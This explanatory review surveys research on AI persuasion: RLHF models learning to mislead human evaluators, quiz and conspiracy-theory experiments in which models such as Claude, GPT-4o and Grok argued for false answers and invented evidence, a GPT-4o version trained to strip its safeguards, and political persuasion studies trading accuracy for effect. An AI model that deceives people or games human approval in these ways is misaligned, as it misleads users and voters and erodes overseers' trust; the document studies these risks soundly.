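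The programs became more convincing but harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (short, separate pieces of code with a clear purpose) and a more tangled structure. The students couldn't easily follow the logic, so they relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. If clarity is part of good writing, people's approval of the programs increased even though the writing got worse.

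Later work has weakened these results considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the reading passages very short. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passages. The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it, so the model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

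When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model that could handle them, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They also had the model reason before answering. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passages explains most of the difference in results.

The replication covered only the reading task with the general reward, and it didn't rerun the experiment with human readers. The original researchers told the replicators that the missing information was part of the design, because human judges often can't see everything either. That is true in some real situations, but the paper hadn't mentioned it, and a developer training a reading assistant would normally let it read the text.

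The original experiment still shows that people accept more wrong answers when a model has learned little besides how to argue well, but it isn't good evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such models. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The size of the problem probably depends on how well the reward can detect mistakes. Wen and colleagues' own results support this, because the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when they rewarded correctness directly.

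Training a model to win sales or votes can reward deception, because an advertiser earns money from a purchase even if the advertisement was false. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models to compete for simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. According to *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, another language model played the audience, so the gain in sales may not carry over to real customers. The rise in deception is more worrying, because the models learned it from a goal that many companies would consider normal. Researchers have also used reward models to train directly for political persuasion.

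### What developers allow

Developers' rules for their models mostly treat requests for persuasive text as legitimate. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the highest-ranked rules, but many others are defaults that users can change. Objectivity has been a default since the first version in 2024, so a user can ask for an essay arguing one side.

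OpenAI's limits concern targeting and scale more than persuasive language. The company commits not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. A model may write general political arguments, but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or demographic group to change their political views. The rule would allow an essay in favour of a lower voting age and forbid a message that plays on one voter's fear of losing her job.

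Other rules in OpenAI's Model Spec cover the model's influence on the user. The 2024 version included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The 2025 version forbids a model from steering users to pursue its own agenda. OpenAI now relies partly on this document to deal with persuasion.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, based on whether a statement is sincere. Claude must not lie when it speaks for itself. A persuasive essay that a user requests is "performative" rather than a lie, because both the user and Claude know that it doesn't necessarily express Claude's view. When Claude tries to influence someone on its own account, it may use evidence and sound arguments, and may appeal to emotions only if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It must not exploit psychological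 weaknesses. The constitution adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

These distinctions protect the user better than the eventual reader. An applicant who asks for a cover letter knows that it is one-sided and that a model wrote it, but the employer may know only that it is one-sided. The constitution treats helping with a text that might mislead a third party as a question of harm, separate from Claude's own honesty. A rule against manipulation at scale is also hard to apply within a single conversation, because a propagandist can request a hundred letters to newspapers one at a time, and each request will look like one from an ordinary citizen.

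Models don't always follow their developers' rules, either. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against developers' published guidelines, using models as judges. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average when it judged its own answers, but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. In March 2026, OpenAI published its own tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026).

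## Experiments that used the same skill to inform and to mislead

Experiments on opinions about subjects such as space exploration or content moderation show how far people moved, but not whether they ended up better informed, because such opinions can't be marked right or wrong. With quiz questions, researchers can record whether a persuader changed someone's answer and check whether the new answer is correct. They can also have the same persuader argue for right answers on some questions and wrong ones on others, and compare the effects.

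### Quiz takers and their persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment with 1,242 people in the United States. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions: 180 worked alone, 354 chatted about each question with another participant, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the chat partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice might not be helpful.

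The 50 most persuasive people and the most accurate quiz takers each earned a £10 bonus, twice the standard fee. Some questions were ordinary trivia, and some paired the right answer with an invented one, such as a civilisation called "Shiamesh". Others asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks.

| | Alone | With a human persuader | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
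| Followed the persuader, all questions | – | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Followed advice towards the right answer | – | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Followed advice towards the wrong answer | – | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Accuracy when steered right | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when steered wrong | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

The compliance rate is the share of answers that match the persuader's advice, including answers people would have given anyway. Because the direction of the advice was random, someone who ignored the persuader would still have matched it about half the time. Human persuaders therefore raised compliance by about 10 percentage points and Claude by 17.5, a larger relative difference than the one between their raw rates of 60% and 68%.

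Claude's honest advice raised accuracy by 12.2 points and its deceptive advice lowered it by 15.1. People who worked alone got 70% right, so accuracy could rise by only 30 points but fall by 70, and the larger drop doesn't show that Claude was better at lying than at informing. When the researchers left out the 12 questions that more than 90% of people answered correctly alone, honest advice raised accuracy by 15.3 points and deceptive advice lowered it by 10.9. Whether Claude looked more helpful or more harmful therefore depended on the difficulty of the quiz. Without the easy questions, Claude's lead over people in arguing for right answers was no longer statistically significant, but its lead in arguing for wrong answers was significant.

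A second study, with 559 people, used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 as the persuader and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. People who worked alone got 75.3% right. DeepSeek's honest advice raised this to 83.6%, and its deceptive advice lowered it to 57.8%. This study had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with the first study's human persuaders, using only the types of question that both quizzes included.

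On those questions, people followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and human persuaders 59.3% of the time, which was not a significant difference. But DeepSeek was significantly better at arguing for wrong answers, where people followed it 34.7% of the time and humans 28.2%. People followed Claude more often overall than DeepSeek, at 67.2%, though the two models did not differ significantly when arguing only for right answers or only for wrong ones. Comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than those within the first study, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the studies.

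### Why the models' advantage faded

Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each further question, so its lead was about 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and lost nearly all of that lead. The decline came mainly from deceptive advice. Compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by 1.6 points per question, while compliance with its right answers did not fall significantly.

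People seem to have become warier of Claude after it argued against answers they knew. When some quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, their compliance with Claude then fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Compliance with human persuaders hardly changed after the same experience. This is reassuring, but someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject has few chances to notice that it is misleading them.

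Knowing that the persuader was an AI probably doesn't explain the decline. About nine in ten people recognised Claude as an AI, but half of those with a human partner also thought their partner was an AI. Among people with human partners, those who thought this followed the advice about as often as those who didn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that quiz takers became more resistant over time because the models' messages repeated the same rhetorical patterns far more than people's did.

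The researchers also examined the wording to see why the models were persuasive. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while people wrote about 14 and used much simpler vocabulary. Claude also hedged less and used more "maximizers", words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "totally". Of the five features the researchers analysed together, only maximizers significantly helped to explain Claude's advantage, and they accounted for only about 1.5 of its roughly 8 points. DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude but was less persuasive, so confident wording is at best a small part of the explanation.

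Both models and people also made things up. When Claude had to deny that Darwin sailed on the Beagle, it named HMS Endeavour instead and claimed to remember this from a history of science class. A human persuader said the ship was called the Terrier, after the builder's favourite breed of dog, and claimed to have read Darwin's letters. Claude's instructions presented the task as a game in which its partner had agreed to be lied to, so the experiment measures how well Claude could mislead someone, not how often it would do so unprompted.

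### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known experiments on persuading people towards accurate beliefs used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now an old model. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The model summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which argued against the theory using the details each person had given. The exchange took about eight minutes on average, and participants then rated their confidence in the theory again. A control group discussed a neutral topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

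In the original analysis, the conversations reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the control in one study and 12.3 points more in another, an average reduction of about 20%. In the first study, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect had not measurably faded ten days or two months later. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview. A professional fact-checker judged 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model true and one misleading.

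*Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern in June 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand published corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of the original 2,190, and still found a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

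### What carries the effect

Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people in *Just the facts* (2025). The effect remained when the model announced that it wanted to change people's minds, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It disappeared only when the model had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. The model needed something that worked as evidence, but this experiment couldn't show whether the evidence had to be true.

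The message seems to matter more than who delivers it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, introduced GPT-4o to some of their 955 participants as an AI and to others as an "expert", and found no significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and other poorly supported beliefs by 5. The 10-point drop is close to the 11 points that the 2024 researchers found using the same recruitment company, whose participants tend to be less attentive. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, also concluded that chatbots succeed even though people perceive them as AI.

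The method also works on beliefs tied to prejudice. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports an experiment with 1,224 people who endorsed such a theory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced their belief in it, and participants who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which few facts were available. The researchers recruited 472 people in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with the model reduced belief in participants' own theories by about 7 points compared with a chat about something else, and by about 6 compared with a list of known facts. After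 the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on evidence and more on asking questions, urging caution and pointing people to credible sources.

Effects on later beliefs were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had discussed it with the model were less suspicious about a second one. After the Kirk conversations, the researchers found no effect on belief in theories about a later church shooting, but they did find a small reduction in general conspiracy beliefs.

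These conversations are also harder to score for accuracy than a quiz. The model had instructions to reduce belief in the theories before anyone had all the facts, and would have had the same instructions if one had later turned out to be true. A fair assessment would have to compare people's confidence with the evidence available at the time.

### Talking people into them

Costello, Pennycook and Rand had left open whether AI would be equally persuasive for false claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the model argued either for or against it. Because participants started out unsure, their belief could rise or fall, whereas the 2024 experiments included only believers. An automated fact-check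 rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further to remove its safeguards. This model reduced belief in a theory by 12.1 points when arguing against it and increased belief by 13.6 points when arguing for it, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second experiment, the ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar shifts of 12.9 and 11.9 points, respectively. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations when told to, so its safeguards made almost no difference.

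The averages do not show how far individual people moved. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard arguments against their theory shifted their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. False belief spread through many small shifts, while some people gave up a theory almost completely. A second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief to below its starting level, but a real propagandist would not provide one.

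Participants didn't reliably give deceptive arguments lower ratings. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of arguments for conspiracy theories at 4.11 out of 5 on average, and that of arguments against them at 3.84. By the formula behind OpenAI's percentile, a random conversation promoting a theory would have about a 59% chance of being rated higher than a random one debunking it. Across all four experiments, however, the model's overall ratings were slightly higher when it argued against the theories. So a high rating is poor evidence that a reader has learned something true.

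Even when the model promoted a theory, most of its claims were accurate. According to the fact-check, 26.5% were false in the first experiment and 22.8% in the second. In the third, the researchers told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It remained about as effective at reducing belief, but the increase in belief when it promoted a theory fell to 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations, the model didn't promote the theory as told, often because presenting the facts led it to argue against it.

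When GPT-4o did promote the theory under this rule, its effect was still about two-thirds as large as before, even though only about 6% of its claims were false. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Researchers who study political conversations often check claims one by one, but that can't detect this kind of misleading by itself. To know whether people ended up better informed, researchers also have to check what those people concluded.

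### Differences between newer models

The fourth experiment used leading models of early 2026 from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI. The instructions allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models had to promote a theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | Share of its claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
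| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, so belief fell. The other three models could each promote or debunk a theory effectively. Claude's claims were false about half as often as Gemini's but raised belief more, so inventing evidence more often did not make a model more persuasive.

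The researchers also had participants write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it. Among participants who heard arguments against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, each raised that proportion by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than what they believe in private. Such caution would slow the spread of a false claim through social networks, but it wouldn't help someone who believed the claim and acted on it alone.

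### One score for opposite effects

These experiments show why a single persuasiveness score can't distinguish helping people from harming them. Suppose a persuader raises accuracy by T points when it argues for right answers and lowers it by F points when it argues for wrong ones. If it argues for the right answer on a share q of questions, its average strength and its net effect on accuracy are

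strength = q × T + (1 − q) × F

net effect = q × T − (1 − q) × F.

The two formulas differ only in the minus sign. The table applies both to Claude's results from the quiz, where T was 12.2 and F was 15.1.

| Questions on which Claude argues for the right answer | Strength | Net effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 12.3 points | +10.8 points |
| 50%, as in the experiment | 13.7 points | −1.5 points |
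| 5% | 15.0 points | −13.7 points |

The strength score is almost the same for an adviser who is nearly always right and one who is nearly always wrong, and it is slightly higher for the harmful one. On this quiz, Claude would have had to argue for the right answer on about 55% of questions to leave people no worse off. The calculation assumes that T and F stay the same as q changes. In practice, people would probably trust an honest adviser for longer. That would widen the gap between the two advisers' net effects, but the strength score would be no better at showing which adviser is honest.

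Someone concerned with misuse could reply that a balanced score still measures the harm a model could do, because a propagandist chooses which direction to persuade people in. The GPT-4o results support this. A researcher who had measured only how well the model talked people out of conspiracy theories would have predicted, to within two points, how well it talked people into them. Testing only the first is also much easier to justify ethically than running a test that spreads false beliefs.

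But this shortcut would have failed badly for GPT-5.2, which was persuasive against conspiracy theories and usually refused to promote them. The DeepSeek results raise a different problem, because a balanced score would have hidden the advantage that matters most to someone who wants to mislead people. The model's overall compliance rate did not differ significantly from that of human persuaders, but it was significantly better at leading people to wrong answers.

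The reply is right that strength matters, but that is a reason to measure strength in the harmful direction separately. Researchers need to know how far a model can move people towards false beliefs when it complies with a request to do so, which bears on misuse, and how often it misleads people without being told to, which bears on ordinary use. Anthropic's 2024 score, which averaged results from honest prompts with results from one that invited the model to make things up, gives neither figure.

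To score informing and misleading separately, researchers need an answer key, or at least good evidence about what is true. Many political disputes are partly about values, so researchers can check the facts a model cites about immigration or taxes but can't mark a voter's final opinion as correct.

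## Large experiments on political persuasion

Studies of political persuasion measure how far people's views move, and some also check the accuracy of the model's factual claims. The largest of them, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, worked with researchers from several universities to test 19 models on 707 political issues. The models persuaded people mainly by making factual claims, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

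### What made the models persuasive

UK adults rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, discussed the issue for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. The researchers measured effects against a control group. Across the three experiments, 42,357 people took part, and the published total of 76,977 participants counts some of them more than once. Participants earned their fee after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

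Other participants read a 200-word argument instead. GPT-4o's text shifted views by 6.1 pp, and its conversations shifted them by 2.94 pp more than its text did. GPT-4.5's text shifted views by 6.9 pp, and its conversations by 3.60 pp more. Conversation was about one and a half times as effective as text, so tests that use a single text, such as Anthropic's 2024 study, probably understate how persuasive a model can be. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, 36–42% of their effect remained.

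The researchers then varied the models, their training and their instructions.

| Change | Added attitude shift |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.59 pp |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 pp |
| A reward model picks the replies of open models | 2.32 pp |
| A reward model picks the replies of companies' own models | 0.63 pp |
| A prompt to give information instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 pp |
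| Personalisation | 0.43 pp |

The first row comes from a line fitted to 17 models, the largest of which used more than 10,000 times as much computation as the smallest. If C is the amount of computation, the line is

attitude shift = constant + 1.59 × log₁₀(C).

Ten times as much computation therefore adds 1.59 pp. By this formula, a gain of 3.50 pp would take about 160 times as much computation (10^(3.50/1.59) ≈ 160). But OpenAI achieved that gain between two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers treat as equal in scale. The researchers attribute the gain to post-training, although they couldn't see what OpenAI had changed.

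Among the models that companies had post-trained themselves, the researchers found no reliable relationship between scale and persuasiveness. GPT-4.5 was less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, despite probably being much larger. This is another reason to doubt that size explains the rising scores in Anthropic's 2024 study.

Personalisation mattered less than many people had feared. The researchers gave models a participant's first rating and the reasons for it, and in later experiments they also gave details such as age, education and party. None of these methods added more than 1 percentage point to the persuasive effect.

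The choice of argument made a bigger difference. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Of the eight prompts, the one asking for facts and evidence worked best, and the next best beat the basic prompt by 1.37 pp. Two prompts based on well-known campaign techniques did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

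### How the reward model picked replies

The researchers built the reward model by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations whose effect on people's views they had measured. The model learned to predict how persuasive a possible next reply would be, given the conversation so far.

At each turn, the model talking to the participant generated at least 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last experiment. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This process did not train the model that generated the replies.

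For open models, which the researchers could train themselves, this added 2.32 pp to an effect of 7.3 pp, a gain of about a third. The abstract's figure for post-training, "as much as 51%", is a maximum. With the reward model, the small Llama 3.1 8B became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest commercial models therefore can't prevent someone from building a persuasive system out of a small open one. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect on persuasiveness.

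A little statistics shows what limits this method. Suppose the true effects of the candidate replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the reward model's predictions have a correlation of r with them. Picking the reply with the highest score then improves the average reply by

1.63 × r × s with 12 candidates, and 1.87 × r × s with 20.

Eight more candidates add only about 15% to the gain, so better predictions or more varied replies would help more. The researchers suggest that companies' own models write more consistent replies, which would make s smaller and may explain why these models gained only 0.63 percentage points.

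Unlike the reward models in ordinary RLHF, this one was trained on actual changes of opinion. But its training did not separately favor true claims, so it would have learned to give a false statistic and a true one the same score if they had changed people's opinions equally.

### More facts, less accuracy

The researchers used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Prompts that produced more claims tended to persuade better, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more attitude shift. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 with other prompts. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

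An experiment that slowed a model down provided stronger evidence that the amount of information matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people who also argued by text. The models were more persuasive than elite competitive debaters by 4.6 percentage points and professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly.

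The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed its lead to 4.1 pp. When they also limited the AI to the debaters' usual length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and was about as persuasive as the debaters, who were some of the world's best. Its advantage came from writing five times as much, faster than anyone can type. The experiment doesn't show how much length and speed each contributed, because the limit changed both.

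All this looks like rational persuasion if the evidence is sound. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The average rating was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the study's threshold for accuracy.

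But accuracy fell when the most persuasive models used the most persuasive prompt.

| Model | Accurate claims with other prompts | Accurate claims with the information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The share of accurate claims was also 12.5 pp lower for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o than for the older one. The reward model made open models more persuasive but slightly less accurate, by 2.2 pp. Imitating successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 pp without significantly affecting persuasiveness, so accuracy and persuasiveness don't always move in opposite directions.

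The researchers also estimated the effect someone could achieve by combining the most effective model, prompt and training. Such conversations shifted views by 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average condition, and by 26.1 pp among people who had disagreed at first. They contained 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6, with 16% inaccurate. People therefore received more true information as well as more false information, with roughly 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 5 accurate and 1 inaccurate in the average one.

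### Did the false claims persuade people?

AISI's summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, cautions that the fall in accuracy doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. It suggests that a model that has to produce more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material, in which case the errors would be a by-product of the number of claims.

The study gives some support to this explanation. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. This didn't significantly change its persuasiveness, but it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of how persuasive deliberate lying can be. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* quotes a 2025 *Nature*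 study by Lin and colleagues that also found no substantial gain in persuasiveness from attempts to mislead.

People don't seem to penalise false claims. In the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

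Making up facts seemed to help more in Anthropic's 2024 study and in the experiments on conspiracy theories. The topic probably explains part of the difference. A model can find plenty of true facts for or against a higher minimum wage, so making up more may add little. True facts that support a false conspiracy theory are harder to find.

The abstract of the July 2025 preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used the phrase "Contrary to popular concerns" to introduce the finding that post-training and prompting matter more than scale and personalisation. The *Science* version left out the phrase, but both abstracts called the loss of accuracy striking.

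Commentators also differed over whether to welcome persuasion by facts. The Star's opinion column *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025) contrasted the earlier hope that chatbots would correct conspiracy theories with new studies that found a trade-off between persuasion and truth. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, called the models' persuasiveness a good thing. He acknowledged the risk of an arms race in which each side looks for convenient facts and invents them if necessary, but doubted that facts would lose all their value. His optimism is easier to justify when someone has checked the model's claims, since the audience apparently can't.

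### Comparing models with campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The issues were a $15 federal minimum wage and lower, in-state college fees for immigrants living in the United States illegally. The researchers measured how much the conversations raised the share of people who took the side argued for in them.

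In the first experiment, in August 2025, the models raised support for the lower college fees by an average of 20.3 points, while a real campaign video of 30–60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The models also raised opposition to the higher minimum wage by 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the campaign video on this issue with a blank page, so the researchers used an advertisement's effect from an earlier study, 9.7 points, and adjusted it to 5.9 to account for differences between the two studies' participants. The second experiment, in November, had no human comparison, so the only direct evidence that these models outperform advertisements comes from the video on college fees.

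The earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), had found no advantage for AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than short campaign advertisements. In the 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the greater general ability of newer models.

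Changes in the instructions may also explain some of the difference. The 2025 study prompted its models to listen, show compassion and build rapport, much like the deep-canvassing prompt that did worse than a basic one in the *Science* study. Those models typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation, while the newer ones wrote 614 in August and 757 in November. If the amount of information drives persuasion, the older models may have been capable of being more persuasive than the test showed.

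### A league table of skill or of risk

In the November experiment, each model argued against the participant's existing view. It received either a plain instruction to persuade or the information prompt from the *Science* study. The table shows the increase in the share of people who took the model's side.

| Model | Overall | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 points | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
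| GPT-5 | 15.6 points | 20.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 points | 15.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 points | 10.4 points | 13.7 points |

Claude came first overall and Grok last. An earlier Claude model had also led in August. Claude's lead over Grok is fairly clear. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, it was 6.0 points, about three times the standard error of the difference. Claude's lead over GPT-5 was 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

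The ranking also depends on the prompt, which averaging the two prompts hides. GPT-5 came first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt, which nearly halved its persuasive effect. Asking for information therefore doesn't make every newer model more persuasive, although its benefit was one of the main results in the *Science* study.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues had a model rate ten features of the conversations. Suggesting an action, such as phoning a representative, had the strongest association with attitude change, while named sources and figures had almost none. But a chatbot may suggest an action only after someone has started to agree, which would make the suggestion a result of persuasion, not its cause. The ratings also measured how prominent sources and figures were, not how many claims the chatbot made, so they don't directly contradict the finding about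 the number of claims.

A company could advertise first place in this table as proof that its model argues well. The researchers present the same scores as a measure of risk, though they also call persuasion a legitimate and central part of democratic debate. Customers and safety teams should not rely on the overall column.

Someone who wants help with a campaign leaflet will probably give a plain instruction, so the plain-prompt column, where GPT-5 does best, is more relevant. But the ranking doesn't account for accuracy, and it depends partly on how well a model replies to objections in conversation, which a leaflet doesn't require.

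A propagandist can use whichever prompt works better with each model. Compared that way, Claude loses its lead, and GPT-5 (20.4 points) and Claude (20.3) are equally dangerous. The models carried out the task in every conversation but one, in which Claude discussed both sides, so refusals barely affected the table's measure of ability. That makes the table more useful for judging misuse than the games in which Claude refused to play. But arguing about the minimum wage is an ordinary request, so the results don't show whether these models would help someone deceive voters.

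Later results also put Claude models near the top. Hackenburg and colleagues called Claude Opus 4.6 the most consistently persuasive model in their experiments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports a side experiment on universal basic income in which Claude Sonnet 5 shifted attitudes by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek V3.2 by 0.56. Both models had the same task, but the difference between them is only about twice its likely margin of random error.

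### From opinions to actions

The model or prompt that scores highest for changing opinions may not be the best at getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models talk to 14,779 UK adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

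The information prompt again did well at changing opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the effects on opinions and on signing had a correlation of 0.05, though with so few combinations the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5.

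Hackenburg and colleagues found a plausible reason for the mismatch. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who already did. Supporters may need prompting to act more than they need new information. That prompting can be a fair reminder or can exploit guilt, and the signing rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

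The effects on opinion also fade. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp when participants were contacted again after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to an undetectable level. Such conversations would probably help a campaign most shortly before a vote, unless it repeated them.

### Do people choose to have these conversations?

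In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested how many people would respond to advertisements for such conversations on Meta's platforms. One advertisement, which offered a dollar for a conversation, reached 8,253 users, and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Even if each of those conversations had the maximum effect estimated in the *Science* study, 15.9 pp, the average shift among everyone who saw the advertisement would be only 0.14 pp.

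The researchers estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. They assumed that a video would keep only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, the lowest estimate from 12 experts, while the chatbot would keep all of its effect. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effectiveness.

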